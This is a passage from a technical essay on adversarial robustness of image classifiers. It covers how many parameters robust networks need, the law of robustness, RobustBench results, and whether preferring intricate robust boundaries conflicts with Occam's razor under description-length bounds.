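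Sanyal and colleagues distinguish their example from results about how much data learning needs by noting that both of their classes can be learned from polynomially many samples. For the discs, one correctly labelled example is enough to choose between the parity rule and its opposite, and the adversarial VC dimension of lines is only 3. A learner restricted to lines fails on the discs because no line is robust there. The class with hidden flaws does contain a robust classifier, but no proper learner can identify it.

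## How many parameters does a robust network need?

Sanyal and colleagues could use a hypothesis class of only two rules for the two rows of discs because they knew which rule was robust. Someone who trains a network on photographs has to choose an architecture without that knowledge, and training then searches all the functions the network's weights can express. The VC dimension of this class grows with the network's size. Bartlett and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks of a fixed depth, it is proportional to the number of parameters, up to a logarithmic factor.

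Network size is therefore the strongest challenge to the claim that robustness does not require more capacity. If robust networks need more parameters than accurate ones, then robust networks must come from a larger class within the same family.

### Fitting a ball around every point

A network memorises n labelled points if it returns the right label at each one. It memorises them robustly at radius μ if it returns the right label everywhere in the ball of radius μ around each point. Both definitions concern only the training examples.

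Ordinary memorisation takes few parameters. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √n parameters are enough to memorise any n points that satisfy a mild separation condition, and that this is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √n is about 224, and the weights that connect the inputs add to that. The low count is a little misleading because each weight needs a very large number of digits.

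Robust memorisation can require much more capacity than ordinary memorisation. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) considered classes that can fit every labelling of every set of n points more than 2μ apart, with each label holding throughout a ball of radius μ around its point. They proved that such a class has a VC dimension at least proportional to nd, where d is the number of input coordinates. If only the points themselves must be labelled correctly, a network class with a VC dimension of order n log n is enough.

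The factor d comes from the freedom to place the balls. Suppose a red training point lies at s and a blue one at −s, where every coordinate of s is 1 or −1. The two points are 2√d apart, so balls of radius √(d − 1) around them don't overlap. Let e_j be the point with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere. It lies at distance √(d − 1) from s if the jth coordinate of s is 1, and from −s if that coordinate is −1. A classifier that is correct throughout both balls must therefore label e_j red if the coordinate is 1 and blue if it is −1. Since the signs in s are arbitrary, the class has to produce every labelling of e_1, …, e_d, which means it has to shatter these d points to be robust on two training points. With n/2 such pairs placed far apart, it has to shatter nd/2 points, which is 77 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

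This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' example, because Gao and colleagues require a single function class to fit every labelling robustly. Photographs fall between the two cases because their labels follow a pattern, but nobody knows the pattern in advance.

### The ratio of radius to separation

In 3,072 dimensions, the balls in this argument have radius √(d − 1), which is 99.98% of the largest possible radius, √d. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) gives bounds for other radii in terms of ρ, the radius divided by half the class separation. At ρ = 1, the radius is the largest that the nearest-neighbour classifier guarantees.

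At smaller ratios, the class only has to shatter about 1/(1 − ρ²) points for each pair of training points, instead of d. That is five points at ρ = 0.9 and one at ρ = 0.5, where the argument no longer shows that robustness requires extra parameters. For CIFAR-10, a common l2 attack radius is 0.5 and half the class separation is 1.41, so ρ is about 0.35.

A different argument shows that robustness still requires extra neurons at that ratio. Suppose the origin is blue and the d points e_1, …, e_d are red. A single neuron can separate them by adding up the coordinates, since the sum is 0 at the origin and 1 at every red point. But with 100 coordinates its l2 margin is only 0.05, a tenth of the largest possible margin, 0.5. Kim and colleagues proved that a network that memorises these points robustly needs at least ρ²d neurons in its first layer. For d = 100, that is 25 neurons at ρ = 0.5 and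 81 at ρ = 0.9.

The proof uses input changes that don't affect the first layer's output. A layer of m neurons computes m weighted sums, and the changes that leave all of them the same form a subspace of at least d − m dimensions. The squared distance from e_j to this subspace averages at most m/d over j, so at least one red point lies within √(m/d) of it. The balls have radius ρ/2, so if ρ exceeds √(m/d), some point in that red point's ball and some point in the blue ball differ only by a change in this subspace, and the network must give them the same label.

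With n and d as in CIFAR-10 and ρ = 0.35, the bound is about 380 neurons, and a fully connected first layer of that width needs 1.2 million weights for the 3,072 inputs. A convolutional layer can meet the width requirement with far fewer weights because it reuses them across the image. For example, 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels produce 16,384 outputs from 432 weights.

Kim and colleagues also proved upper bounds for fully connected networks. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the d weights that any network needs to read its input.

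| Ratio ρ | Parameters that are enough | Largest such ρ for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | 0.00000007 |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) | 0.0036 |
| from there to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ | 1 |

When the balls are tiny, robustness requires no extra parameters. The network projects the inputs to a few dimensions, divides that space into a grid, and gives each cell one label, much as the parity rule does by rounding. If every ball fits inside a cell, the network only has to memorise one number per ball. In the middle range, some balls cross the edges of cells, and the theorem allows the network to be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of a ball. The theorem therefore does not guarantee low adversarial error in this range, because an attacker needs only one wrong point. Kim and colleagues can remove this small region of error by adding neurons that switch abruptly between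 two values.

At ρ = 0.35, the last row gives an upper bound of about 7 billion parameters and the lower bound is about 1.2 million, so the true requirement could be anywhere between them. The best earlier general upper bound was about nd² at every ratio, from *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) by Yu, Gao and Zhang. That paper also showed that under the l-infinity norm, the first layer needs at least d neurons when ρ is at least 0.8 and there are more than d points. Kim and colleagues extended this result to any ρ above 0.5.

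*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves that the width need only grow with the logarithm of n, but the construction works only for ratios up to about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Projecting the data to m dimensions shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d), while the balls around the points keep their radius and start to overlap as m falls. The usual attack radius is about twenty times too large for a network this narrow.

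### The law of robustness

Memorisation bounds cover the hardest datasets of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, instead assume random data and measure robustness by a function's smoothness, using its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of l2 distance. If a function outputs 1 or −1 at a training point and has Lipschitz constant L, its sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L of that point.

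Their theorem says that any function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million, which is also how many numbers it takes to store the training images. With a hundredth as many parameters, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is ten times as large.

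The theorem has three assumptions. First, a small change to the parameters must change the function only slightly, and the parameters must not be enormous. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them stays close to its average with high probability, as is true of Gaussian data or points on a sphere. Third, the labels must contain noise, and the function must fit them more closely than the underlying pattern does.

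The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes at least one of these values with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it matches all n random labels is then around e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a finite collection of about e^p functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², the collection is unlikely to contain a function that fits the labels.

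About nd parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of the right sign at each training point and add the bumps together, which requires storing n points, each with d coordinates and a label. The result is essentially a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier.

It is less clear how far the law applies to real datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the number of pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. This lowers the requirement to about 1 to 10 million parameters. They compare this estimate with an experiment by Madry and colleagues (2018), who adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

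Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiment measured l-infinity robustness on test images, while the law concerns l2 smoothness and training error. By similar reasoning, they suggest that robust ImageNet networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. That range assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With their figure of 14 million images, a dimension of 40 gives 560 million parameters, a size that robust ImageNet networks had already reached.

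The noise assumption matters even more. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants and requires nε² to be at least 4,096·ln(16/δ), where n is the number of training examples, δ is the failure probability, and ε is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise variance. ε therefore cannot exceed the noise variance. With MNIST's 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, ε has to be at least 0.63, which for two-class labels requires about a fifth of them to be wrong. The constants are probably far from the best possible, but as proved the theorem does not cover clean MNIST labels.

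Without noise, a small smooth function could fit the data, as the parity rule fits the discs. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments in which early stopping helped.

A large Lipschitz constant also does not imply a small margin. A network whose output jumps from −1 to 1 exactly midway between the classes has a huge Lipschitz constant and the best possible margin. The law therefore limits smoothness, and it limits adversarial error only for classifiers whose margins come from smoothness.

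Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang study data without isoperimetry in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). Bubeck and Sellke's limit on parameter size is necessary for networks with three or more layers, but they left open whether two-layer networks need it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the two-layer case.

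### Exponential size for new inputs

A network that is robust around its training points can still be fragile elsewhere. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied data with well-separated classes and found that moderately more parameters than training examples are enough for high robust accuracy on the training set. On new inputs, however, the robust error can stay above a fixed constant unless the network's size is exponential in the input dimension d.

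A counting argument suggests where the exponential size comes from. The pixel space of CIFAR-10 has room for 5³⁰⁷² points far enough apart that any labelling of them can have the nearest-neighbour margin. A class of networks would need a VC dimension of at least 5³⁰⁷² to reproduce every such labelling. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most with the square of its number of parameters, so no network that anyone could build would be large enough.

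Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues show that a network of size exponential in k is large enough to be robust. If the required size doubled with every dimension, a robust network would need about 10⁹²⁵ parameters for 3,072 dimensions, a trillion for 40, and a thousand for 10, though the real constants could change these numbers greatly. The number of parameters needed for robustness thus depends mainly on how simple the data are, and estimates of k for image datasets are rough.

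### What larger networks achieve

Larger networks are also more robust in experiments, but the gain is smaller than the theory might suggest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table compares networks of several sizes from two papers on its CIFAR-10 list. Within each paper, these networks had the same number of generated images to train on. The percentages are accuracy under attack at l-infinity radius 8/255, and the parameter counts are approximate.

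| Network | Parameters | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 414 million | 64.6% | not listed |

With one million generated images, a network 24 times as large gains 7.5 percentage points, and adding another 147 million parameters gains only 0.4 more. None of the networks shows a jump like the one on MNIST, but even the smallest is well above the size at which Madry and colleagues saw that jump, so a threshold may exist below the sizes people now use.

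Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of size and data more systematically. They trained eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters adversarially on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss to the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. More parameters shrink only the first term. With good generated images, the best use of ten times as much computation was to make the network about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, more of the computation had to go into size.

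E remains even with unlimited parameters and data, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the rest enough that the original labels no longer fitted. Adding parameters can't remove that part of the error, because a reasonable answer for those images is marked wrong.

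Their best network still held first place on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% without an attack. Over a quarter of test images are therefore either misclassified or have a margin below 0.031, although the training images would allow a margin of 0.106. The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images split among 100 classes, was 42.7%.

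### Large networks that are still fragile

The lower bounds above give sizes below which a network cannot be robust, but they don't imply that a larger network will be. RobustBench includes a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training that classifies 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none under attack. The same architecture reaches 67.7% under attack after adversarial training with 20 million generated images. Both networks belong to the same hypothesis class, so the first was large enough to be robust.

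Better training methods have also improved robustness without adding parameters. Madry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 has 44.0% accuracy under attack on the leaderboard, and a later network with the same architecture and no additional data has 58.0%. This 14-point gain is larger than the gain from making a network 24 times as large.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) links the difficulty of robust memorisation to the failure of standard training to produce robust networks. If fitting the balls around the training points is much harder than fitting the points themselves, a network that minimises the ordinary loss will fit the simple features first and neglect the complex robust ones. Adding parameters makes a robust solution possible, but the ordinary loss does not favour it over a non-robust one.

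Gao and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a wide enough network brings the loss on attacked training examples close to the lowest value possible near the initial weights. Under further assumptions that value is close to zero, so a large enough network can be trained to fit the attacked examples. The guarantee holds only for the attack used in training and doesn't cover new inputs. The required width is also unrealistic. For deep networks it grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers, and the width needed for a robust solution to exist near the initial weights can be exponential in the input dimension.

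## Does preferring robust boundaries violate Occam's razor?

Larger networks take more bits to describe, and so do boundaries with more pieces if each piece is listed. If robustness needs either, Occam's razor seems to count against robust classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues reply that more complex boundaries might not violate the razor, because their VC dimension need not be higher. But VC dimension measures a class of classifiers, and people usually apply the razor to single classifiers. Description length does apply to single classifiers, and learning theory has a theorem about it.

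### The razor as a theorem

Blumer and colleagues formalized the razor in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also an efficient learning algorithm.

Suppose a language gives each classifier a code of b bits, and no code is the beginning of another. The sum of 1/2^b over all classifiers is then at most 1. A classifier with natural error above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Setting ε to (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m makes this δ/2^b, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all classifiers. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m examples satisfies

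R(h) ≤ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.72% for a classifier of 100 bits and 7% for one of 1,000 bits. For a lookup table that stores one bit per example, it is 69%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing randomly between two labels. The bound is therefore useful only if the classifier's description is much shorter than the list of labels it fits.

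The language must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose the 10,000 labels are coin flips. After seeing them, someone could invent a language in which the lookup table has a one-bit code. The formula would give an error of at most 0.04%, but the table's real error on new inputs is 50%. The proof fails here because it multiplies the chances of fitting each example, which is valid only for a classifier chosen independently of those examples.

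Philosophers call a version of this trick the subfamily problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, answers that the guarantee is about what will probably happen when someone chooses a language before drawing a sample, so it doesn't support a language tailored to a sample already drawn.

### The same bound under attack

The proof uses only one fact about errors, that a given classifier is either right or wrong on each example. The same is true under attack, because either some permitted perturbation of the example makes the classifier wrong or none does. Replacing "fits the example" with "is right throughout the ball around the example" therefore gives

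R_adv,γ(h) ≤ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

for every classifier that is right throughout all m balls.

An attacker can make the VC dimension of the robust loss class much larger than that of the classifiers, but that does not happen here. Each code specifies one classifier, and each classifier has one pattern of mistakes under attack, so there are never more patterns than codes.

For the class with hidden flaws, which no proper learner can learn robustly, description length is a better guide than VC dimension. The VC dimension is misleadingly low, at 1, but the version with 300 inputs contains one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs. If all of them have codes of the same length, specifying one takes about 271 bits. With 100 training examples, the bound is 1.9, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. More data does not help in the larger versions, because the number of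 bits grows in proportion to the number of examples.

Being right throughout every ball is a demanding requirement. Passing the attacks used in adversarial training does not prove that a network meets it, because an attack can miss errors. For a simple rule such as the parity rule on the discs, one can prove directly that the requirement is met.

Under Occam's razor, a learner who wants low natural error looks for the shortest classifier that fits the training examples, while one who wants low adversarial error looks for the shortest classifier that fits the balls around them. Any classifier that fits the balls also fits the examples at their centres, so the second learner's classifier is never shorter than the first's. Choosing a longer classifier because the shorter one is not robust is consistent with the razor, just as it is consistent to choose a parabola when a line doesn't fit the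 data.

### Two descriptions of one staircase

The penalty for the extra length depends on the description language. Take 100 pairs of discs from Sanyal and colleagues' example, with 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. Suppose the language uses 20 bits for each number, so that a line takes 60 bits. Suppose also that a program to round the coordinates, add them and return the parity takes 50 bits more. The robust boundary between the discs has 199 segments, which take 3,980 bits to list at 20 bits each.

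| Description | Bits | Bound on natural error | Bound on adversarial error at l2 radius 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line | 60 | 0.4% | none, because it does not fit the balls |
| Round, add, parity | 110 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| List of 199 segments | 3,980 | 28% | 28% |

The 50 extra bits add only 0.0035 to the bound and remove an adversarial error of 14%. The full length of the list of segments adds about 0.28, yet the classifiers in the last two rows agree on every point an attacker can reach. The list would need about 350,000 examples to get the guarantee that the program gets with 10,000. For 1,000 pairs of discs, the program would stay the same length, while the list would be so long that its bound exceeded 1.

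The program is short because the language contains rounding and parity. Choosing such a language takes less hindsight than it may seem to, because most programming languages contain both. A language with loops but no rounding could also describe the staircase briefly, as an instruction to repeat one step 100 times.

The learner need not know the grid's position in advance either. The parity rule failed when the discs moved by half a unit, and letting a learner choose any grid spacing made the VC dimension infinite. But in a language with 20-bit numbers, specifying the spacing and the two offsets takes 60 more bits, which adds 0.0042 to the bound. The limited precision leaves finitely many grids, and the bound includes only the bits needed to describe the one the learner uses.

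The forum post *Occam's Razor* notes that the choice of language changes a description's length by at most a constant, because anyone can write an interpreter for one language in another. Defenders of description length often conclude that the choice hardly matters, but the constant can be large compared with the data. An interpreter of 1,000 bits adds 0.07 to the bound at 10,000 examples, and one of 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) adds 6.9. With ten million examples, the larger interpreter adds only 0.007.

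No choice of language makes every robust classifier short. With 30-bit strings in Nakkiran's Construction 2, a robust classifier has to compute a function that almost always takes about a billion bits to describe in any language fixed beforehand. Guaranteeing an adversarial error of 1% through the bound would then take about 74 billion examples. The fragile rule that reads the clue takes only a few bits to describe, so preferring short descriptions conflicts with wanting robustness on this task.

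### Does simplicity deserve the credit?

All this assumes that the theorem is a good reason to prefer simple classifiers. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2023) discusses Pedro Domingos's distinction between two razors. The first is to prefer a simpler hypothesis because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to prefer it because, among hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have a lower error on new data.

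A robust but intricate boundary may well conflict with the first razor, since a staircase is harder to read than a line. Only the second razor would give a reason to expect the staircase to be less accurate, and Domingos rejects that razor as a general principle. He argues that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which the more complex one is.

He also argues that the theorem does not support the second razor. If one picks a small set of hypotheses before seeing the data and one of them happens to fit, that hypothesis will probably do well on new data, whether or not it is simple. For example, one could pick 1,024 random programs in advance, each a million bits long, and number them so that ten bits specify any of them. If one happened to fit 10,000 examples, its error would be at most 0.1%, the same guarantee that a ten-bit program gets.

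Judea Pearl made the same point in 1978, and in 2020 Daniel Herrmann turned it into an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which selects from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. A reply to Herrmann, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, says that the original papers and influential textbooks can easily be read as treating such theorems as relevant to justifying the razor. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but objects that the razor is about truth, whereas the theorem is about performance on new data. Shalizi's objection matters less here, since adversarial error is itself a measure of performance.

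These criticisms make it easier to accept intricate robust boundaries. If the guarantee comes from having few candidates rather than simple ones, a complex-looking candidate is as trustworthy as any other the learner listed in advance.

Sterkenburg agrees that the theory does not measure the simplicity of single hypotheses, because a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another, but he defends a version of Occam's razor for classes of hypotheses. The VC dimension of a class does not depend on how we describe its members, and it measures how many patterns the class can fit, which he considers a reasonable meaning of complexity. Since a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee, a learner who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class as simple as prior knowledge allows. Without the limit set by prior knowledge, the learner would choose a class with a single member,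 which leaves nothing to learn.

This razor does not count against Sanyal and colleagues' parity class, because the class has low capacity. Sterkenburg also notes that how "wiggly" a hypothesis looks depends on the coordinates, since a one-to-one transformation of the space can straighten any curve that seems too complicated.

Robustness limits that freedom. A transformation that straightened the staircase would also distort the discs and the balls around the inputs, while the attacker's limit would still apply to the original coordinates. Once the norm is fixed, the task determines how many straight pieces a robust boundary needs. The number of bits needed to describe those pieces still depends on the language.

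### Trading fit for simplicity

Modern networks belong to classes that are too rich for the advice to keep the class simple. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper therefore defends a second norm, that a learner should trade fit for simplicity. Structural risk minimisation, a method due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, does this by dividing a rich class into a sequence of simpler ones, fixed in advance. It then minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the simpler class and shrinks with the weight that the learner gave that class beforehand. If every class contains one classifier with weight 1/2^b, a standard version of the resulting bound is

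R(h) ≤ training error + √( (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Sanyal and colleagues' example with wrong labels shows how this trade can favour the robust classifier. With 1,000 training examples, 10% wrong labels and 20 binary digits, a parity rule takes 20 bits. Its training error is about 10% and its penalty is 9%, so its bound is 19%. A union of intervals that fits every label needs up to about 250 boundary points. At 20 bits per point, it takes 5,000 bits, and the resulting penalty of 132% makes its bound useless. The learner therefore chooses the parity rule and leaves the wrong labels unfitted. Fitting those labels made the union of intervals fragile, so here the simpler description is also the more robust one. The calculation does not include an attacker, and the robustness benefit depends on the task.

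An obvious objection is that this justification is circular. John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity only stands in for facts about the domain, so ranking hypotheses by simplicity helps only if the ranking matches those facts. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues partly support this view. They divided a class of classifiers into a simple part and a complex part, and compared structural risk minimisation with picking the best-fitting classifier from the whole class. Their bound favoured structural risk minimisation when the truth lay in the simple part, and picking the best-fitting classifier when it lay in the complex part.

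Sterkenburg replies that a strategy can be sensible without being a claim about the world. Structural risk minimisation comes with a guarantee even if the truth is complex, while choosing the best-fitting classifier from a class with infinite VC dimension has no comparable guarantee. A complex truth may take more data to find, but the learner can tell from the bound how far to trust its current classifier. He admits he has not proved that every method with such a guarantee must trade fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which compares candidates on data held back from training, might be an exception.

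In his reply, he defends having some ordering but does not specify which one to use. A learner who ranks pixel-based lines first and one who ranks rounded coordinates first both follow the norm. If they look only at unperturbed examples of the discs, the first will choose a fragile classifier and the second a robust one.

### The ordering built into networks

A neural network has its own ordering of functions, which one can measure by repeatedly drawing the weights at random, before any training, and counting how often each function appears. For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, each 1 or −1, and returns red when w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The three weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. There are 16 ways to label the four possible inputs.

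| Function | How many there are | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both inputs, or depends on only one | 6 | 10.8% |
| Gives one input pair a different label from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether x₁ and x₂ are equal | 2 | 0 |

One neuron cannot compute the last two functions, so they never appear. It can compute the other 14, and those that need both inputs are less than half as likely as the rest.

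Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a bias of this kind in deep networks. According to the summary of their work in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, the map from weights to functions favours low-complexity functions, which helps networks generalise. The bias must be strong to do this, because the number of functions with b-bit descriptions can double with every extra bit. Mingard and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that it is strong enough to offset this growth.

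If networks have such a bias, their number of parameters is a poor measure of the complexity of the functions they learn. In one set of experiments, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the best-generalising network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

The probabilities also define a language, in which a function that appears with probability p can have a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. That is 3.2 bits for the first group in the table and 4.5 for the second. The bounds apply to this language because it can be fixed without seeing the data.

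A strong built-in preference for short descriptions may explain why standard training selects fragile classifiers that Occam's razor barely favours. Suppose a learner draws classifiers at random, each with probability 1/2^b, where b is its description length in bits, and keeps the first one that fits the data. On the discs, it is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely to draw the 60-bit line as the 110-bit parity program, yet the same 50 bits worsen the guarantee by only 0.35 percentage points. So the preference can be almost absolute even when the theorem gives little reason for it. If the learner has to fit the balls instead of their centres, it rejects the line however often it draws it.

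Gradient descent does not draw classifiers at random, and its biases depend on the neurons and the labels. The calculation is still consistent with the slab experiments, in which networks did not use complex features that would have given larger margins.

The built-in ordering does not suit every task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that the bias comes from ReLU activations, and introduces a way to learn new activation functions for a given task. On several tasks, the learned activations performed better than ReLU by making networks favour more complex functions. On image tasks, the best learned activations were nearly identical to ReLU and to GeLU, a smooth relative of it, so Teney and colleagues conclude that the usual bias is near-optimal for image classification.

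That result does not settle whether the bias is good for robustness. On the discs, a bias towards lines would be ideal for natural error but would still leave 14% of inputs open to attack. In Min and Vidal's experiments on MNIST, changing the activation function could also make a network more robust without making it less accurate. Repeating the search for activation functions with adversarial error as the target could test whether the same is true of photographs.

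### How short would a robust image classifier have to be?

For photographs, Sanyal and colleagues' defence of intricate boundaries would need a robust classifier with a short description in a language chosen in advance. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an adversarial error of at most 10% only if the classifier is right throughout every ball and its description takes no more than about 7,200 bits. That is 900 bytes, less than a third of the 3,072 bytes in one CIFAR-10 image.

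Known classifiers are far from this. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has large margins on the training images, but storing those images takes 1.2 billion bits, and the formula gives a bound of about 17,000 instead of 0.1. A WideResNet-28-10 with 37 million parameters also takes about 1.2 billion bits at 32 bits per parameter. These figures do not show that either classifier generalises badly, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. A much shorter description of a classifier that behaves in the same way may also exist, just as the parity program is much shorter than the list of 199 segments.

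The disc example therefore proves that preferring robust boundaries doesn't in principle contradict Occam's razor, because a robust boundary can be intricate and still have a short description. It doesn't provide such a description for photographs. A suitable language would give the robust classifier a short description if recognising objects robustly is like the discs, but no language fixed in advance would do so if it is like Construction 2.

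More data would relax the requirement. With 100 million independent images, a classifier could take up to 14 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes, and still have a guaranteed adversarial error of at most 10%. A network with 11 million parameters would meet that limit at 1.3 bits per parameter. But if a generator produced the images, as in the largest training runs on RobustBench, the guarantee would apply to new images from the generator, not to photographs. The classifier would also have to classify every point correctly in all 100 million balls. The 11-million-parameter network on RobustBench that trained on that many images classified only 58.5% of test images correctly under attack.
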